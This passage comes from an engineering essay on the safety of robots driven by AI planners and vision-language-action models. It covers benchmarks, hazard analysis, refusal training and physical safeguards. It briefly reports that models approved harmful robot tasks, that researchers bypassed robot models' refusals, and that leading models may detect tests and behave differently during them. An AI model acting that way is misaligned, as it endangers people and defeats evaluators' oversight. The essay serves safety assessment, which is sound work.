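Developers can combine the designs by letting a planner call a VLA model as one of its tools. A planner with a fixed list of skills is easier to assess than a VLA model, which has no such list, because engineers can test each skill separately. But harmless skills can combine into a harmful task. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. Picking up a cup and moving it across a table are both ordinary skills. With 20 skills to choose from, a ten-step task has about ten trillion possible sequences, too many to test.

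### What developers offer in late 2026

Google DeepMind released its current robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says any developer can use the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, but only early-access partners can use the VLA models. The larger VLA model controls a humanoid's whole body. In a demonstration, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, and developers can typically adapt it to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

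Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a field-wide pattern of dazzling demonstrations by machines that are far from ready for the home.

In the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. This includes any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, this rules out the bin-picking cell, because the arm could drop a casting on somebody's foot. A robot maker who wants to use the planner there would at least have to show that something else prevents such an injury.

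Factories would need much more than safety from these models. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models that can handle objects and generate low-level robot actions. It checked each one against 149 criteria based on the needs of industry, including response time, perception, safety and the cost of integration. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and models that did well in one area were typically weak in others.

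A language model helped make these decisions, and the researchers validated the process against expert judgements. Some scores may be low because developers left safety measures out of their publications. But a notified body could not give credit for undocumented measures either, so the survey is a fair measure of how ready the models are for assessment.

### Hazards that nobody can list

The HAZOP for the person detector produced 400 combinations to check. Suppose a home contains 200 kinds of object, a robot can do 20 things with each, and five kinds of people might be nearby. With ten guidewords, that makes 200,000 combinations, and the number grows whenever a new kind of object enters the home.

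The operational design domain is also harder to define. The casting cart's domain covers conditions such as aisle width and the state of the floor. If a robot takes spoken instructions, its domain also has to cover who may give them, in which languages, and what happens when the voice comes from a television.

A company can avoid much of this by narrowing the robot's job again. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a model is safe in general, it may be appropriate to validate robots for particular operational design domains. A humanoid that only moves boxes between two stations poses few hazards, whatever model controls it. But its owner gives up most of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

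A company other than the robot's manufacturer usually owns the model and decides when to change it. Google DeepMind built ER 2 on its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, supplies it to other companies over the internet, and refers them to the Flash model card for known limitations. If Google changes the model, robots from many manufacturers could change on the same day. A manufacturer can try a new version on ten robots first, but only if the supplier keeps the old version available for the rest.

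Running the model on the robot should make it easier to keep a fixed version, but models that run on robots are smaller. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* that smaller, faster models generally did worse on tests of physical safety. For example, GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising what injury a situation could cause.

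Finally, a robot can now cause harm even when all its parts work. Machine builders already plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a worker bypassing a light curtain, but a light curtain doesn't take instructions. A user can tell a robot that follows spoken instructions to take away a person's crutches, so the user's intention becomes a possible cause of injury. Jailbreaks, which were irrelevant to the person detector, also become a possible failure.

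### A safety element without stated assumptions

Developers evaluate general-purpose models without knowing which robots will use them. The nearest equivalent in conventional safety engineering is the "safety element out of context" in ISO 26262. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how carmakers will use the element and develops the element based on them. A carmaker then checks that the assumptions hold for its own vehicle.

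McDermid and colleagues find these elements hard to assure because engineers have to analyse every possible use. The electric motor in their example had only a few arrangements, and a motor interacts with the car through a few quantities, such as torque, speed and temperature. Its supplier can at least specify a range for each quantity. The supplier of a general-purpose model can't set similar limits, because the model accepts any sentence and any image.

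A typical evaluation also lacks the written assumptions. A developer could supply some for the robot maker to check, for instance that the robot lifts no more than 2 kg, that only trained adults instruct it, and that an independent PL d function stops it when someone comes close. A benchmark score alone can help a robot maker choose between two models, but *ARC* (2026) points out that passing Google's latest safety benchmark does not certify a system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

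### ASIMOV and common sense about injuries

That benchmark belongs to the ASIMOV series, which tests semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses the term for the countless commonsense constraints on working around people. For example, a robot should not hand hot coffee to a child, even if it can do so without exceeding speed or force limits.

Jindal and colleagues tested leading models of September 2025 on the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its scenarios come from US hospital injury reports and a list of typical robot limitations, and people supplied the correct answers.

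| Part | Test material | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Three leading models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average; top models judged the effect of an action correctly 74% of the time |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | GPT-5 was 40% less accurate than on text; Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment to intervene by 0.75 seconds on average |
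| Constraints | 164 generated images, each with a limit that the robot must respect | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at naming a danger in a written description than at staying within a robot's limits when working from a picture. In one constraint test, the model is told that each arm can carry 10 kg and both together 20 kg, then must point out the objects it may lift. A robot that received one such request an hour and broke the limit 38.6% of the time would break it about once every two and a half hours.

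Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 further examples to list the objects in the image, mark whether each one met the constraint, and only then answer. The trained model broke fewer limits than any other major model, a large gain for so little data. But the training images came from the same process as the test images, so the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen.

They hope that closing the remaining gaps will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. A better score alone won't achieve that. Even a perfect result on 164 images would show only that the violation rate on similar images is below about 1.8%, with 95% confidence. For many of these limits, engineers have a better option than improving the model. For example, the robot can enforce a 10 kg limit by raising the object a few millimetres, measuring the load with the force sensors in its arm, and putting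 the object down if it is too heavy.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls involving a VLA model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to what a planner does on a real robot. But according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), benchmarks for such decisions still lack faults that occur at a set moment and surroundings that change during the task, such as a person walking in while the robot lifts a box.

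Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The arm in the bin-picking cell restarts only after someone outside presses a reset button, because a worker may be crouching where no sensor can detect them. A robot that restarts by itself depends on its perception both to stop and to decide that everybody has left. Google DeepMind describes a similar feature of an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*.

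### Instructions that a robot should refuse

Azeem and colleagues tested how language models would treat different people if they controlled a robot. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences, such as one in which a security robot rates a person's risk as low, medium or high. They then measured the probability of each ending for people of different genders, ethnicities, religions, ages and disabilities. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". When a robot needed help to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 almost always preferred to ask a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability.

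Much of this is unfair but not dangerous in the narrow sense of safety. It becomes dangerous if a rescue robot uses the same judgements to decide whom to help first. Narrow components can discriminate too. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin, and in the bin-picking cell a missed person is a dangerous failure.

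In a second experiment, on harmful instructions, the researchers told each model that it controlled a robot with arms and asked it to rate 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee. They counted a model as unsafe if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model failed. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user, and several rated it acceptable or feasible to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

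The approvals are alarming, but the "feasible" ratings are weaker evidence. A robot with arms can wave a knife, and rating that task as feasible doesn't mean a model would carry it out. The paper can't show how often current models would follow such an instruction, because it first appeared in June 2024 and its models rated tasks in a table without moving a robot. The rule that one failure is enough makes sense for finding hazards, as in early aircraft tests, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

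Current models are more likely to refuse openly malicious requests, but researchers have bypassed the refusals of models that control robots. Robots can also cause harm without anyone intending it. Zhu and colleagues show a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water.

### Training limits into the model

Developers have also tried to make VLA models safer through training. SafeVLA uses constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the model to complete tasks while keeping unwanted events within a set limit. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this method treats safety as a penalty to weigh against success and does not enforce the limits while the robot is running.

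*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains an extra network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid unsafe states from its current position. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot can avoid those states, and concentrates on recovery when it is near them. Across five benchmarks of navigation and object handling, this method cut the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA, so improving safety need not make a model less useful.

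The gain is still small compared with what a performance level requires. If dangerous commands also fell by 57%, so would the two-channel bound for a guarded robot, but adjacent performance levels typically differ by a factor of three to ten. The safety scores used in training also come from a vision-language model, and *ROBORMBENCH* found that such models can score the same motion differently when someone rewords the task.

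Practising on a real robot is expensive, and mistakes can break things. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the VLA model inside a learned video simulation that predicts collisions. However, the model can learn to avoid only the collisions that the simulation predicts.

### Which upstream methods are worth using

Red teaming is the most valuable addition because it can uncover hazards that no team would think to list. It works best on the finished robot, among the tools and objects that will surround it in use. Each harmful sequence of actions the testers find can become a new limit or test. Leading models can often detect tests and may behave differently during them, so the team should also review recordings of the robot's ordinary work.

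Refusal training is useful for requests that are dangerous because of their purpose, which a force sensor cannot detect. But engineers should not count it when they calculate a performance level, because nobody has established how often it fails.

The case for written behavioural rules is more mixed. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) gave models different sets of rules, called constitutions, and measured how often their judgements on scenarios from the first ASIMOV benchmark matched the desired answers. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements matched 89.7% of the time under one generated constitution, 93.2% under another, and 92.0% under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which were written for fiction. The choice of rules made a difference of only a few percentage points, at least when the model was judging situations rather than acting in them.

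Rules are more useful when engineers turn them into checks outside the model. Zhu and colleagues propose a system with three such checks, or gates, but the planner and all three gates share one safety policy. If that policy doesn't cover liquids near electrical equipment, the planner and every gate could miss the hazard of milk above a power strip. To avoid this common-cause failure, engineers should base at least one gate on something other than the shared policy.

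Physical safeguards such as a hard-wired emergency stop, a speed limit and a separation distance still apply, because they don't depend on the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a physical layer in Google DeepMind's own design, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. But engineers no longer know which object the robot will be holding, so they have to set the limits for the most dangerous one it could hold.

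### Handing over a knife

Suppose a robot arm works behind the counter of a factory canteen, and a cook on the other side says, "Hand me the knife." A planner like SayCan scores each skill by multiplying how well it fits the instruction by how likely it is to succeed. Holding out the knife scores 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), and putting it on a tray scores 0.29 (0.3 × 0.95). The robot therefore holds out the knife, perhaps with the blade toward the cook.

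The team can add a rule that the robot must put sharp objects on the tray with the handle towards the person, then withdraw. To enforce the rule without relying on the model, they can keep all the knives in a rack with a switch in each slot. When a slot is empty, a conventional program disables the robot's skill for holding things out.

Force limiting can't make the direct handover safe. If the arm stops at a contact force of 50 N, a padded surface of 5 cm² presses on the skin with 10 N/cm², while a knife point of 0.5 mm² presses with 10,000 N/cm². To match the pad's pressure, the team would have to lower the limit to 0.05 N, about the weight of a 5 g coin, and the arm could then do no useful work.

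The team therefore has to keep people away from the moving blade. An arm that moves at 250 mm/s and stops as quickly as the one in the earlier example needs 271 mm of separation, before allowances for reach and measurement error. A blade that extends 200 mm beyond the gripper raises this to 471 mm. The gripper should also close by spring force, so it keeps hold of the knife when the emergency stop cuts the power.

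| Situation | Planner | Physical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The cook asks for the knife | Puts it on the tray | Limit the arm's speed and keep people 471 mm away |
| The cook reaches for it too early | May react too late | Stop the arm |
| The planner mistakes the knife for a spoon | Tries to hold it out | The rack switch blocks the skill |
| Someone tells the robot to frighten a colleague with the knife | Should refuse | Keep the blade out of reach, but allow the threat |
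| A child asks for the knife | Should refuse and call an adult | Allow the robot to put it on the tray |

In the last case, the robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still give the child a knife. The canteen can prevent this by keeping children out of the kitchen, which is more reliable than any refusal training. A family can't keep children out of its home. It could lock the knives away from the robot, but if it wants the robot to cook, it must rely on the model to recognise a child and refuse the request.
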